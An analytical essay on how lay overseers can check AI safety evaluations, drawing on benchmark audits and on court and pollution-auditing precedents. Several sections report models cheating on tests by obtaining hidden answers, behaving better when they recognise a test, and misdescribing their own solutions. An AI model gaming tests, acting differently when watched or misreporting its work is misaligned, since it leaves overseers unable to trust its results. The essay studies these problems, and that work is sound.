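A low score may reflect weak elicitation, and elicitation that suits one model can be wrong for another. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *EvalDetectBench*, which measures how well models can tell a test from real use. They showed each model transcripts and asked closed questions about where they came from. An earlier benchmark had picked five questions that worked well on GPT-4.1 and put them to every model. Li and colleagues instead used a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions for each model from a pool of 20.

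Li and colleagues found that questions that worked well on one model could do little better than guessing on another. The fixed set of questions understated some models' ability by up to 0.08 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect discrimination, but on GPT-5.4 it did about as well as the tailored questions. They conclude that nobody can know in advance which models a fixed set will suit.

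An overseer may want the plan to list exact prompts, but last year's prompts may elicit weaker performance from this year's model. The plan could instead set a method for choosing prompts, such as trying 50 on a separate set of tasks and using the best five. A clerk can check whether the developer followed that method, but it takes an expert to judge whether the 50 prompts were well chosen.

A test may use the wrong tasks even if the model performs at its best. The biology test uses short tasks with markable answers, but the overseer fears that a model could guide an amateur through weeks of failed experiments. A model might do poorly on the tasks and still give good advice once a user describes what went wrong, or do well on them and be little help to someone with poor manual skills. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports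 on a November 2026 Anthropic paper, which argues that single-prompt tests and refusal rates may not show how models behave in real situations. Anthropic wants tests that follow a conversation as it develops. An accurate record of 200 single answers does not show how a model would respond to the twentieth message in a conversation.

### Faulty marking and leaked answers

The companies that used SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, had good reason to think it was sound. It consists of 500 problems taken from real repairs to open-source software. A model reads a description of a fault and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI built this version in 2024 from an older, flawed one by having three engineers independently review each of 1,699 problems and keeping those that passed.

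In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 of the benchmark's 500 problems, which its o3 model had failed to solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138. In 35.5%, the hidden tests required details that the description didn't mention, such as a particular function name, so they rejected fixes that worked. In 18.8%, the tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to write.

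OpenAI sampled the problems most likely to be faulty, so the 59.4% does not apply to the whole benchmark. But 59.4% of 138 is 82 problems, so at least 16% of the full 500 were faulty. A model that solved every problem except those 82 would score 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier. A reader could easily have taken that slow progress as a sign that the models were reaching their limits.

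The same kind of fault could reverse the result of the biology test. The marking scheme marked 118 of the model's 200 answers wrong. If 38 of those answers, about a third, were in fact right, the model solved 120 tasks and should have failed the test. The log would still be accurate, because it records the mark that the scheme gave each answer.

OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the material in training. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. OpenAI then used another model to question leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google about the benchmark. Each could reproduce the original fix or specific details of the description for at least some problems.

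When a test's answers leak into a model's training data, they raise its score, and the danger depends on the test. On a test of hacking or virology, a model that has memorised answers looks more dangerous than it is, which is an error on the side of caution. But a developer that knows about the leak may dismiss a high score that the model earned fairly. On a test of good conduct, such as honesty, a model that has learned the expected answers looks safer than it is. The records of the test can't show the leak, because it happened months earlier, when the developer collected the training data.

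OpenAI recommended that developers switch to another benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, and later audited it. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes two reviews of the suspicious tasks among the 731 public ones. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 tasks broken, while human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation. The best models' pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. By either count, fewer than 80.3% of the tasks were sound, so a model with that score must have passed some broken ones.

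Some hidden tests in SWE-Bench Pro were too lenient and let incomplete fixes pass. The engineers found this fault in 9.4% of the benchmark and the agents in 4.1%. When two careful reviews of the same tasks differ that much, a lay overseer can't expect to estimate the fault rate by reading the questions. OpenAI notes that AI models now make such faults easier to find, which should help developers that look for them.

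### Three measurements from one set of runs

The evaluator METR measures a model's ability by giving it more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. From the results, METR estimates the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time.

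In June 2026, METR (2026) applied this method to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI gave it the final model, a version without the usual safeguards, and the raw text of the model's reasoning. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same software. It counts as cheating any attempt to raise the score by exploiting a fault in the test or breaking the rules of the task. On some tasks, the model obtained information about hidden tests or the expected answer instead of solving the problem. METR's estimate depended on how it counted those attempts:

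| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | None given; far beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably |

Suppose an agreement barred the release of any model with a time horizon above 40 hours and counted cheating as failure. A clerk would record 11.3 hours and let the release proceed. The rule would have prevented the developer from choosing the most convenient of the three figures, but it would not have made 11.3 the right one. Someone hiring the model to write software would reasonably count cheating as failure, while someone worried about a model getting past its controls might see a successful cheat as evidence of that ability. Leaving the cheating attempts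 out avoids choosing between these views, but it left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks.

METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and had not reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It based this on other test scores OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI abilities. This is reasonable evidence, but it did not come from the test METR had set out to run.

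Because the model cheated openly and OpenAI found and shared other incidents, METR thought that OpenAI would probably catch more serious problems too. It added that it could become more worried if future models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. METR says that an ordinary test before release can't settle whether such models behave better or hide their misbehaviour, because that requires deep access to the company's internal systems. An overseer who counts incidents would see a fall from 20 to two as an improvement in either case.

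### Models that recognise a test

In September 2025, Apollo Research and OpenAI reported an attempt to train models not to break rules covertly. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 fell from 13% to 0.4% across a varied set of tests. But the trained models also wrote more often in their reasoning that they were being tested. The researchers found evidence that this awareness reduced covert behaviour, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the improvement. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a post by researchers from the same two organisations, states that such awareness had already influenced the results of tests of models' conduct.

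Newer models are better at recognising tests. Li and colleagues gave 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where 0.5 means guessing. The newest model from each of the three companies with closed models scored highest in its family. Li and colleagues asked the models directly whether each transcript came from a test, so their results don't show how often a model considers the question unprompted or acts on the answer.

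A model that recognises a test doesn't always behave better. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (December 2026) draws on a study by the company's researchers Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), the study compared how six models behaved in a test of whether models respect warnings and in similar situations from real use of OpenAI's coding tool. All six did worse in the test, by between 10.2 and 37.4 percentage points. The models' reasoning mentioned being in a test in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

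The result seems to have depended on what a model thought the test was for. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match test cases to real ones only approximately, and that six models are too few for firm conclusions. But an overseer can't correct for the problem by assuming that every model is a little worse than its test results. OpenAI has also warned, according to Infobae, that a test may look realistic to one generation of models but artificial to the next, so it can become less valid even if its wording stays the same.

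A November 2026 forum post, *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, found the more familiar effect, that a model cheats less when told it is being tested. Its author, peralice, reported that Anthropic's Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of attempts at one test, but in only 7% when the instructions said that the task was part of a benchmark. The same sentence barely affected its predecessor, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. The post describes a few days' work, and the comparison covers a single test environment. On a wider set of tests, Fable 5.2 cheated so rarely that peralice at first suspected that the grading software was raising false alarms, but a closer look showed that the model had misdescribed its own solutions.

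A log in which a model never mentions being tested is weak evidence that the model didn't recognise the test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau, 2026) examined six open models, all probably much smaller than the leading commercial ones. A pattern inside each model distinguished test questions from real conversations better than chance. But a second model, used to check the answers, found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of each model's responses, and the internal pattern was a very poor predictor of which responses did show signs. The measure of the internal pattern was fairly crude, which could explain some of the mismatch. Transluce, a nonprofit AI laboratory, found that models' answers change slightly depending on who the user appears to be, and its head told Krywko that newer models' written reasoning no longer reveals this.

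An expert faced with this uncertainty can decline to draw a conclusion. Heidari and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's documents in which an outside evaluator declined to assess a leading model's alignment because its outputs so often included remarks that it was in a test. A lay overseer with the same file would have had a complete set of scores and no obvious reason to reject them.

Test conditions can also mislead when a model does not detect that it is being tested. The biology tasks give the model a few tools and a limited time. After release, customers may connect it to other software, leave it running for days or have several copies work together. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that results vary for more reasons as testers move from a single model to a whole system and then to several agents. Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box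 GPAI Evaluations*, argue that outside testers should be able to examine a model's internal workings, because tests that use only questions and answers can't cover every setting in which people will use the model. They concede that the same model can behave so differently from one use to another that its general risk is hard to state.

Despite these problems, test results still have value. Conrad Stosz of Transluce told NPR that they are among the best evidence the industry has about whether its models are safe. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research thinks there is now fairly strong evidence that current models are not gaming their tasks in pursuit of long-term goals. Experts reach judgements like these by comparing many imperfect tests, but a lay overseer may have only one result and a limit to compare it with.

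### What an audit card tells an expert and a layperson

An overseer that can't find these weaknesses could require the developer or auditor to disclose them. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard form for this. The card records who did the evaluation, what they tested and how, what access and resources they had, how the company chose and paid them, and who reviewed the work. Throughout, the evaluators justify their choices and state their assumptions and limitations. They also state what would make the result obsolete, such as extensive further training.

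Existing reports leave much of this out. Staufer and colleagues scored 20 reports from 2023 to 2025 on nine components, giving 0 for no information, 1 for a little and 2 for a full account. The average was 0.86. Scores were highest for limitations (1.30) and what the evaluators tested (1.25), and lowest for access and resources (0.35) and for selection, payment and conflicts of interest (0.15). None of the reports described what would make its findings obsolete. The scores measure only disclosure, so a report with no outside or internal review could still score 2 on review if it explained that fact.

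Even a short card would be very useful to an expert. A card for the biology test might contain entries like the invented ones below.

| Entry on the card | What an expert could do with it | What a layperson could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Testers did not train the model further on similar tasks | Estimate how much such training would add to the 41% | See that the testers left out a step |
| All tasks were short written problems | Compare them with evidence from laboratory trials | Ask whether a laboratory trial exists |
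| Two markers agreed on 94% of answers | Check whether both used the same faulty marking scheme | Take the figure as reassuring, perhaps wrongly |
| The model mentioned a test in 30% of runs | Compare its behaviour in those runs with the rest | Assume, perhaps wrongly, that the other 70% are sound |
| The result expires if the developer adds a new tool | Judge whether other changes should also count | Withdraw the result when the developer adds one |

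A layperson can use every entry on the card, and the last one is easy to enforce. They can also notice a blank field, compare the card with last year's, or send it to a specialist. If an entry later turns out to be false, the overseer has a written statement to use against whoever signed it. But the card doesn't show how much any weakness matters. A careful evaluator might list nine limitations and a careless one two, which would make the careless evaluator's test look better. An overseer that blocked a release whenever a card listed more than five limitations would give evaluators a reason to list fewer.

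The little evidence about lay readers is discouraging. Staufer and colleagues interviewed ten people who design, run or study evaluations. They report that authors write mainly for technical readers, and that policymakers, who are short of time and technical knowledge, often read the reports only at a high level. Staufer and colleagues recommend a summary for non-technical readers. METR's report shows how useful such a summary can be. It says plainly that none of its figures is a robust measurement and that the public should not rely on its evaluation as formal oversight. A minister could understand and act on both statements, but would be relying on METR's judgement.

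Evaluators also can't disclose weaknesses they don't know about. An honest audit card for SWE-bench Verified in 2024 would have said that three engineers had reviewed every problem, which would have reassured both experts and laypeople. It took an investigation to find the faults. OpenAI has agreed to a similar investigation of some of its safety tests. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce staff will spend six weeks on site examining how well OpenAI's internal tests capture behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

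An overseer could ask the evaluator to add to the card an estimate of the share of dangerous models the test would catch. With that and an estimate of how many models of this kind are dangerous, a layperson could calculate the chance that a model that passes is dangerous. But if one evaluator writes 90% and another writes 50%, that chance is either 1.1% or 5.3%, and the layperson cannot tell which evaluator is right.

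## The argument for policing procedure and leaving substance alone

American judges faced a similar problem in the early 1970s, when new environmental laws brought them disputes over car exhaust, lead poisoning and nuclear waste. Experts gave conflicting figures, and judges trained only in law had to decide whether the government could rely on one of them. David Bazelon, a judge on the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., thought judges should make sure the government followed a fair and open procedure, and should mostly leave the science to others. His colleague Harold Leventhal thought judges had to learn enough of the science to tell whether the government's decision made sense. Bazelon's position provides the strongest case for an overseer that enforces procedure without judging results.

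### A formula for car exhausts

In 1970 Congress ordered carmakers to cut hydrocarbon and carbon monoxide emissions from their 1975 models by 90%. A company could ask the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) for a year's delay if it showed that the necessary technology was not available. The EPA refused every request in May 1972, and four companies sued.

The EPA had data from about 500 test cars. Only one met the limits, and only after the agency left out some high readings that it blamed on engine faults. Nobody had driven that car the full 50,000 miles for which the limits applied, so the EPA used a formula:

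emissions at 50,000 miles = emissions at 4,000 miles × deterioration factor

For Ford's cars, the EPA's factor for hydrocarbons averaged 0.80, which means the cars would get cleaner with age. The National Academy of Sciences, which Congress had asked to study the question, used 2.5. Suppose a car emits 0.30 grams of hydrocarbons per mile at 4,000 miles. At 50,000 miles it would emit 0.24 grams by the EPA's factor and 0.75 by the Academy's. The limit was 0.41, so the choice of factor could decide whether a car passed.

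Leventhal (1973) wrote for the majority in *International Harvester Co. v. Ruckelshaus* that the EPA had never explained why Ford's cars would not deteriorate. The agency had also taken the performance of catalytic converters tested mainly on Ford cars and applied it to a General Motors engine without explaining why that was valid. The court sent the matter back to the EPA for a new decision within 60 days.

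Bazelon agreed with that result but not with the reasoning. He wrote that he did not know enough about "dynamometer extrapolations, deterioration factor adjustments, and the like" to say whether the EPA's approach was statistically valid. He objected that the companies had no chance to challenge the method before the decision, since the EPA published the appendix explaining it more than ten weeks afterwards. He wanted the companies to have a limited right to cross-examine witnesses and a chance to challenge the assumptions, and he would have given the agency perhaps 30 more days for this.

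### Four premises

Bazelon returned to the subject in the D.C. Circuit's *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1976), a case about EPA rules that reduced the lead in petrol. He called the review of scientific evidence by "technically illiterate judges" dangerously unreliable. Together, his two opinions make an argument with four premises:

1. Lay judges often go wrong when they weigh technical evidence.
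2. They can tell whether the decision-maker followed a fair and open procedure.
3. Such a procedure exposes the decision-maker's reasoning to competent critics.
4. The decision-maker responds to the criticism, so its decisions improve.

If all four are true, judges will do more for technical decisions by enforcing procedure than by reviewing the science themselves.

Bazelon expected scientists and the public to examine the science, and he wanted judges to make sure they could. For an AI safety test, this means that the overseer enforces the procedure so that critics can test the two substantive claims. A process audit that only confirms the five procedural claims gives critics no information they can use to test the substantive ones. Such an audit may still be worth having, but Bazelon's argument gives no reason to expect it to make decisions safer.

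### What lay judges get wrong and what they notice

*Ethyl* offers some support for the view that lay judges weigh technical evidence badly. A three-judge panel first threw out the lead rules, with one dissent, because it found that the EPA had made "clear errors of judgment" about the science. The full court then reinstated them by five votes to four.

Part of the dispute was about a study of seven cities, which found no significant link between the lead in a city's air and the lead in its residents' blood. New Yorkers, for example, breathed more lead than Philadelphians but had less of it in their blood. But within each metropolitan area, people in the centre had more lead in their blood than people in the suburbs. The lead companies relied on the comparison between cities, but the EPA relied on the one within metropolitan areas because food is the largest source of lead for most people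 and diets probably vary less within one area. Choosing between these comparisons takes some knowledge of statistics, and Bazelon thought judges who tried would reach "plausible-sounding, but simplistic" conclusions.

Leventhal agreed that the panel had gone too far, but he attributed this to confusion about its role and thought judges could handle technical issues. His opinion on car exhausts partly supports him. He noticed that the EPA had not explained why a car would get cleaner as it ages, a question that takes no engineering training to ask. But he could not resolve a dispute over an engine test that had run hotter than expected. The companies thought the engine had run faster than the EPA assumed, the EPA said a heavy load could explain the heat, and Leventhal found too little in the record to decide between them. A lay reader, then, can often spot a missing explanation but is much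 worse at choosing between two competing ones.

Judging whether a procedure was fair is also harder than it looks. The EPA's record in *Ethyl* did not clearly show which steps the agency had taken and when. Bazelon relied on the court's own reconstruction of events and concluded that the companies had not suffered. From the same record, the four dissenters concluded that the EPA had broken the rules on public notice and comment. One of them, George MacKinnon, blamed an earlier court order that had given the agency 30 days to finish. An overseer that sets a very short deadline can therefore damage the procedure it is supposed to protect.

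The judges disagreed partly because "fair and open" is a matter of opinion. It is much easier to check whether someone followed a list of prescribed steps. Bazelon suggested a record showing when each piece of evidence arrived and how the public could comment on it. An AI developer could keep a similar index for a safety test, with the date of each run, each change to the marking scheme and each reviewer's objection. A clerk could check the index, although someone with more knowledge would have to decide whether the listed steps were enough.

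Some of the criticism in the lead case also worked. The EPA first tried to calculate a safe level of airborne lead with an equation that predicted a person's blood lead from the air they breathed. The companies pointed out the equation's weaknesses, including that it didn't account for how much diets vary. The EPA dropped it and made a more cautious argument about how airborne lead adds to lead from other sources.

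Those critics had laboratories, money and a strong commercial motive. The EPA had a legal duty to consider comments and knew that a court might overturn its rules. An AI developer that publishes a report voluntarily can dismiss its critics, as some medical journals dismissed Goldacre and colleagues' corrections. Bazelon's conclusion also depends on how much enforcing the procedure improves decisions, and the best evidence on that comes from other industries.

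### Leventhal's reply

Leventhal thought judges could not avoid the science. In his separate statement in *Ethyl*, he argued that Congress could give agencies broad powers because courts would stop them from using those powers irrationally, which a judge who doesn't understand the subject can't do. When a company presents facts against a decision, the judge has to look at the agency's reasoning even to see whether the challenge is serious. Leventhal wrote that judges already learned what they needed for patent cases. He thought they needed only enough background to follow the argument, since they would uphold a rational decision even if they would have decided differently.

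He also feared that the public would mistake an empty review for a real one, and thought it better to have no review than "a charade". This is a serious worry about lay oversight of AI. If an overseer announces that the biology test "complied with all agreed procedures", many people will conclude that the model is safe, and some may take fewer precautions than they would have without the announcement.

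Bazelon had written three years earlier that by the time an appeals court reviews a patent dispute, both sides have had full rights to confront each other's evidence, but the carmakers had not had those rights. He also conceded in *Ethyl* that a court could strike down an irrational scientific decision, though it should be more reluctant to do so when it understood the evidence poorly. Leventhal replied that he could not see what they disagreed about if Bazelon accepted some review of substance.

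In practice, Leventhal and Bazelon differed over what a judge should do with an argument he could not follow. Leventhal's judge would keep studying it, while Bazelon's would send it back for the experts to argue about in the open. An overseer with two weeks and no biologists could follow Bazelon's advice more easily. But that overseer still needs some way to recognise an irrational decision, and studying the file may not provide one. Leventhal had briefs from companies that wanted to prove the EPA wrong, and a National Academy of Sciences report that disagreed with the agency. An overseer with only the developer's file would have neither, so even Leventhal's approach depends on informed critics.

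### What later courts kept

The Supreme Court rejected part of Bazelon's approach in 1978. The case concerned a rule that set figures for the environmental effects of nuclear waste, for use in licensing power plants. The Atomic Energy Commission had published its staff's study, taken written comments from more than 40 people and organisations, and held a hearing, but had not allowed cross-examination. Bazelon's court had overturned the rule because it found these procedures inadequate.

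*Vermont Yankee Nuclear Power Corp. v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (Rehnquist, 1978) reversed that decision, with all seven participating justices agreeing. Rehnquist wrote that courts generally may not require more procedure than Congress has prescribed. He argued that if they did, agencies could never predict what a court would want and would protect themselves by holding something close to a full trial every time. Courts would also judge an agency's choice of procedure with hindsight. He also doubted that more procedure automatically produces a better record. But he sent the case back for the lower court to decide whether the existing record supported the rule, so judges still had to look at the agency's reasons.

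An overseer of AI tests can avoid this problem by writing its procedures into the agreement before testing starts. No legislature has fixed those procedures, so they could include cross-examination of the developer's engineers. But if the overseer demands an extra step only after seeing a worrying file, the developer can fairly complain of the unpredictability that concerned Rehnquist.

Leventhal's approach did better. The D.C. Bar calls him the principal author of requirements that an agency disclose the data behind a rule and respond to all significant comments. In 1983 the Supreme Court applied a similar demand for reasons in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm*. The government had cancelled a rule requiring airbags or automatic seat belts in new cars, because carmakers planned to install belts that people could easily detach. The Court found that the agency had never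 considered simply requiring airbags. The justices could recognize this obvious omission without knowing how many lives airbags would save.

The courts treated the National Environmental Policy Act differently. It requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989) concerned a ski resort in Washington State that threatened a herd of mule deer. The Supreme Court held that the law prohibits uninformed decisions but allows unwise ones. Once the Forest Service had properly studied the harm, it could approve the resort without breaking that law, even if the whole herd died.

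In May 2025 the Court gave agencies more freedom over what to study. A federal board had approved an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil out of Utah. It had not examined in detail the effects of the extra drilling and refining, which it had no power to control. All eight justices who took part sided with the board. According to Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025), the majority called the law a "procedural cross-check, not a substantive roadblock", and told courts to ask whether the final decision was "reasonable and reasonably explained". The analysis argues that judges can still intervene if an agency misses something major or seems to have acted in bad faith. The Court said the case was "not close", so the case did not test how far judges should defer.

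A similar rule for AI would make a developer study its model's dangers and publish the results, but would let it release the model whatever it found. California's SB 53 comes close, since it requires frameworks and reports but sets no level of acceptable risk. Such a rule can also be weak when a developer skips a step. Perkins Coie's *Supreme Court Issues "Course-Correcting" NEPA Decision* notes that a court that sends a flawed environmental study back to an agency need not suspend the approval in the meantime. An AI agreement should therefore state whether a missed step blocks the release or whether the developer may fix the paperwork while customers are using the model.

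The comparison with agencies is also limited, because an overseer has less reason to defer to an AI developer than a judge has to defer to an agency. Judges defer partly because Congress chose the agency to make the decision, and because the agency employs specialists and has a legal duty to the public. An AI developer employs specialists too, but it appointed itself to make the decision and profits from the release. A closer parallel would be a court reviewing Ford's own conclusion that its cars were clean enough.

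### When critics cannot see the reasoning

The critics Bazelon relies on need to see the reasoning they are meant to criticise. The EPA published three successive documents on the health effects of lead, so the companies could hire scientists to attack each one. For the biology test, the developer's reasoning is in files that contain hazardous questions, trade secrets and details of its security. The developer has good reasons to keep some of this confidential and a strong temptation to keep the rest confidential too.

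The developer can safely publish part of its reasoning. It could explain why it chose 60%, how it scored repeated attempts and what kinds of task it used, without revealing any questions. If it did this a few weeks before the release, critics could respond while the decision was still open. SB 53 sets no such comment period. Publication would help most with the threshold, since risk experts can debate the 60% figure without seeing the tasks. It would not let a virologist check whether the tasks or the marking scheme are any good.

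The overseer could ask several outside experts to read the full file in confidence and look for problems such as unsuitable tasks. Suppose the tasks are unsuitable and each expert has a 40% chance of noticing. If three experts work independently, the chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.6³, or about 78%. If they all trained in the same laboratory and share its assumptions, the chance may be little better than 40%. Even independent review can fail, as the faulty problems in SWE-bench Verified showed.

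Publishing a document also allows someone who has seen the same mistake before to come across it and object. An overseer arranging a confidential review can't know whom to invite for a mistake that nobody has found yet. Open critics may also be trying to prove the decision wrong, as the lead companies were, while an invited panel usually has no such motive. The overseer could supply that motive by asking one of the experts to argue that the model is dangerous.

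Confidentiality also removes much of the pressure on the developer to respond to objections. If a panel objects in private and the developer disagrees, no journalist or rival scientist will ask why. The agreement would have to replace this pressure with a duty to answer every objection in writing before the release. It should also bar the panel from settling disagreements by a vote, because the one expert who notices a flaw may lose two to one, and the overseer would never hear of the flaw. With these rules, confidential review can restore much of what secrecy removes, provided the experts are competent and independent of the developer.

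### A reason and a good reason

The overseer would then have a list of objections and a written answer to each. It can easily check that no answer is missing, but this shows only that the developer gave reasons. Whether the reasons are good is a separate question, and the exhaust case shows how each question is harder to answer than the last.

| Question about a reason | Example from *International Harvester* | Who could answer it |
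|---|---|---|
| Did the decision-maker give one? | The EPA gave none for predicting that Ford's cars would get cleaner with age | A clerk with a list of the disputed points |
| Does it meet the objection? | The EPA said its decision was consistent with the Academy's findings | A careful lay reader with both documents |
| Does the evidence support it? | The EPA said that a heavy load could explain the high temperatures in an engine test | An engineer |
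| Is the conclusion right? | The EPA concluded that companies could probably meet the limits in 1975 | Nobody, until the companies built the cars |

The second row shows how an answer can meet a formal requirement to respond without addressing the objection. In December 1972 the court ordered the EPA to explain any disagreement with the Academy. The agency replied within two weeks that there was no general conflict. But the Academy had concluded that the necessary technology was "not available at this time". The EPA's answer had some basis, because the Academy had added that the larger companies might succeed under certain conditions. By comparing the documents, however, Leventhal saw that the answer did not explain why the two bodies reached different conclusions.

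Suppose an expert objects that the biology test's short tasks are a poor guide to longer projects. If the developer replies that it takes biological risk seriously, a layperson can see that this doesn't address the objection. If the developer replies that scores on short tasks predict success in longer projects, the layperson can ask for the study that supports this. But if the study had 30 volunteers, only someone who knows the field could judge whether 30 were enough, or whether they resembled the people the overseer fears.

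An overseer that can't judge the study can still decide what happens while the experts disagree. Leventhal did something similar when he compared the harm from wrongly refusing carmakers a year's delay in exhaust limits with the harm from wrongly granting it. He thought wrongful refusal was the greater risk, which was one of his reasons for requiring the EPA to show that its predictions were reliable.

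For the biology test, a wrongful delay costs the developer some weeks of sales and keeps a useful product from its customers, while a wrongful release could contribute to an epidemic. An overseer that considers the second error worse can require the developer to satisfy the objecting expert before release. It would need specialists to estimate how likely each error is, but it would not have to decide which expert is right about the study. However, the rule would let any reviewer hold up a harmless model, and an overseer without expertise would struggle to tell a stubborn reviewer from one who had found a real danger.

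## How outside checks of procedure have worked in other industries

Bazelon's argument holds only if better procedure leads to better decisions. Researchers can rarely test this because regulators usually tighten checks everywhere at once, leaving no comparison group. The Indian state of Gujarat was an exception. In *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) worked with the state's pollution regulator to change the rules for a random half of the factories in a two-year trial, then measured the pollution from the factories' pipes and chimneys.

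### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court introduced yearly audits for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant chose and paid a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, took air and water samples, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator. The scheme had sensible safeguards on paper. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to be recertified every two years, and a firm could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. A firm caught filing false reports could lose its certification.

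The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, but the sampling and laboratory work for a textile plant, the most common kind in the trial, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were therefore probably not taking all the readings they reported.

The trial covered 473 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 240 stayed under the old system and 233 moved to a new one with four changes:

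- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and a plant could not refuse its auditor.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
- Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the readings. They arrived unannounced, typically ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants at the same places.
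- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the last quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Towards the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants under the old system, without warning their auditors. For particulates, the fine dust in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of these plants as over the legal limit, while the back-checks showed 59% over it. Auditors also placed 73% of plants in a narrow band just under the limit, where the back-checks placed only 19%. If plants had been running their boilers to stay just inside the law, the back-check readings would have bunched there too. Duflo and colleagues concluded that auditors were making the numbers up.

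Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time and reported more honestly at the plants where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from honest firms replacing dishonest ones. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where auditors placed 39% of plants just below the particulate limit, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

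About six months after the last audits, average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new system than at those under the old one, mostly because of cleaner waste water. Part of this difference comes from a few very dirty plants under the old system, and it shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 when the researchers cap the most extreme readings. The share of readings within the legal limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant.

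Pollution fell without a clear rise in compliance, probably because the regulator rarely took severe action over small violations. It threatened plants with closure or ordered their power cut off in fewer than 10% of cases when a reading was up to one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% when the reading was over ten times the limit. More accurate audits therefore gave mainly the worst polluters reason to expect severe action, and those were the plants that cleaned up.

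### Why the back-checks mattered

The trial introduced all four changes together, so it can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues give good reasons to think the changes depended on each other. With only a higher fee, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers. Random assignment alone would have ended the competition to be lenient, but an underpaid auditor could still have skipped the sampling. And nobody could have paid a bonus for accuracy without a second measurement.

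Other comparisons in the data support this. When the bonus for accuracy began, reported pollution under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old system. This is weaker evidence than the main result because the researchers did not assign the bonus at random and had to make assumptions about what the trend would have been without it. They also found tentative signs that auditors became more accurate at old-system plants soon after a surprise back-check at another of the auditors' clients.

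Back-checks, in which engineers from the colleges repeated an auditor's measurements, let the regulator find out whether the auditor had told the truth without relying on the auditor's paperwork. A lay overseer could compare the two readings without knowing any chemistry, but taking the second reading required competence. The engineers could do it because they used the same equipment and standard methods as the auditors, and because everyone agreed what a milligram of dust per cubic metre meant. Without the second reading, a lay regulator would have seen qualified auditors, three visits a year and complete files, but could not have told from these whether the auditors' readings were true.

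The trial has limits. Duflo and colleagues point out that two years may have been too short for auditors and back-checkers to learn to collude. They estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant and produced benefits worth about $7,300, but they call these figures far from definitive. About 30% of plants filed no audit report in a typical year under either system, and some may have stayed out because they were among the dirtiest. The auditors also had to advise plants on how to control pollution, and nobody back-checked that advice.

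### Plans that inspectors did not have to judge

Regulation can change behaviour without anyone checking a measurement or telling a company what to do. Under management-based regulation, the law requires a company to study its own risks and plan how to reduce them, but lets it choose the methods and often the targets. In the late 1980s and the 1990s, more than a dozen American states passed pollution-prevention laws of this kind. A factory had to list the toxic chemicals it used, trace where they went and look for ways to use less. The laws generally did not require inspectors to judge whether a plan was good, and many did not require the factory to carry it out.

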